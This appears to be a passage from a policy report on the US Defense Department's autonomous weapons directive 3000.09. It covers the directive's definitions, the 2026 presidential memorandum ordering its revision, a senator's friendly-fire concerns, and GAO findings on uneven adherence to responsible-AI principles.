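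A definition in the original 2012 directive shows how hard this kind of drafting is. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined an "unintended engagement" as one that damages people or objects that the operators did not intend as targets. If Hawley is right, the Hornet's loss easily fits this definition. The Tornado's crew also died by mistake, but the soldiers intended to hit the track on their screen, which they believed was a missile. Whether that engagement was "unintended" depends on whether "target" means the track or the aircraft.

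### The version in force and the evidence of compliance

According to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, the 2023 version was the first major revision since 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the most recent update in March 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

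The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December no public report of a new version had appeared, so the January 2023 text was apparently still in force, though the department may have revised it without publicity.

The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's adoption of artificial intelligence. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition describes a person on the loop, but it does not cover whether that person understands what the monitor shows or has time to correct anything.

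Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would protect US and allied forces if it revised its autonomous weapons directive so quickly. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire. DefenseScoop obtained the letter, and its article *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the directive's review.

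For a report published on 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which include weapons and tools for tasks such as processing surveillance. The GAO asked about six principles of "responsible AI" from a 2021 Pentagon memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not align with these principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment.

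The principles are not binding rules, but Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's plan for putting the principles into practice. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO also found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The office responsible had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and a council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

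The GAO's report is a rare public measure of whether the department follows its own guidance. However, its survey relied on 10 officials' accounts of their own projects, some of which were at an early stage. The published findings concern general principles and the department's efforts to apply them, not the directive's rules on interfaces. They do not show whether a trained crew could tell from any particular weapon's display which mode the weapon was in or what it was about to do.
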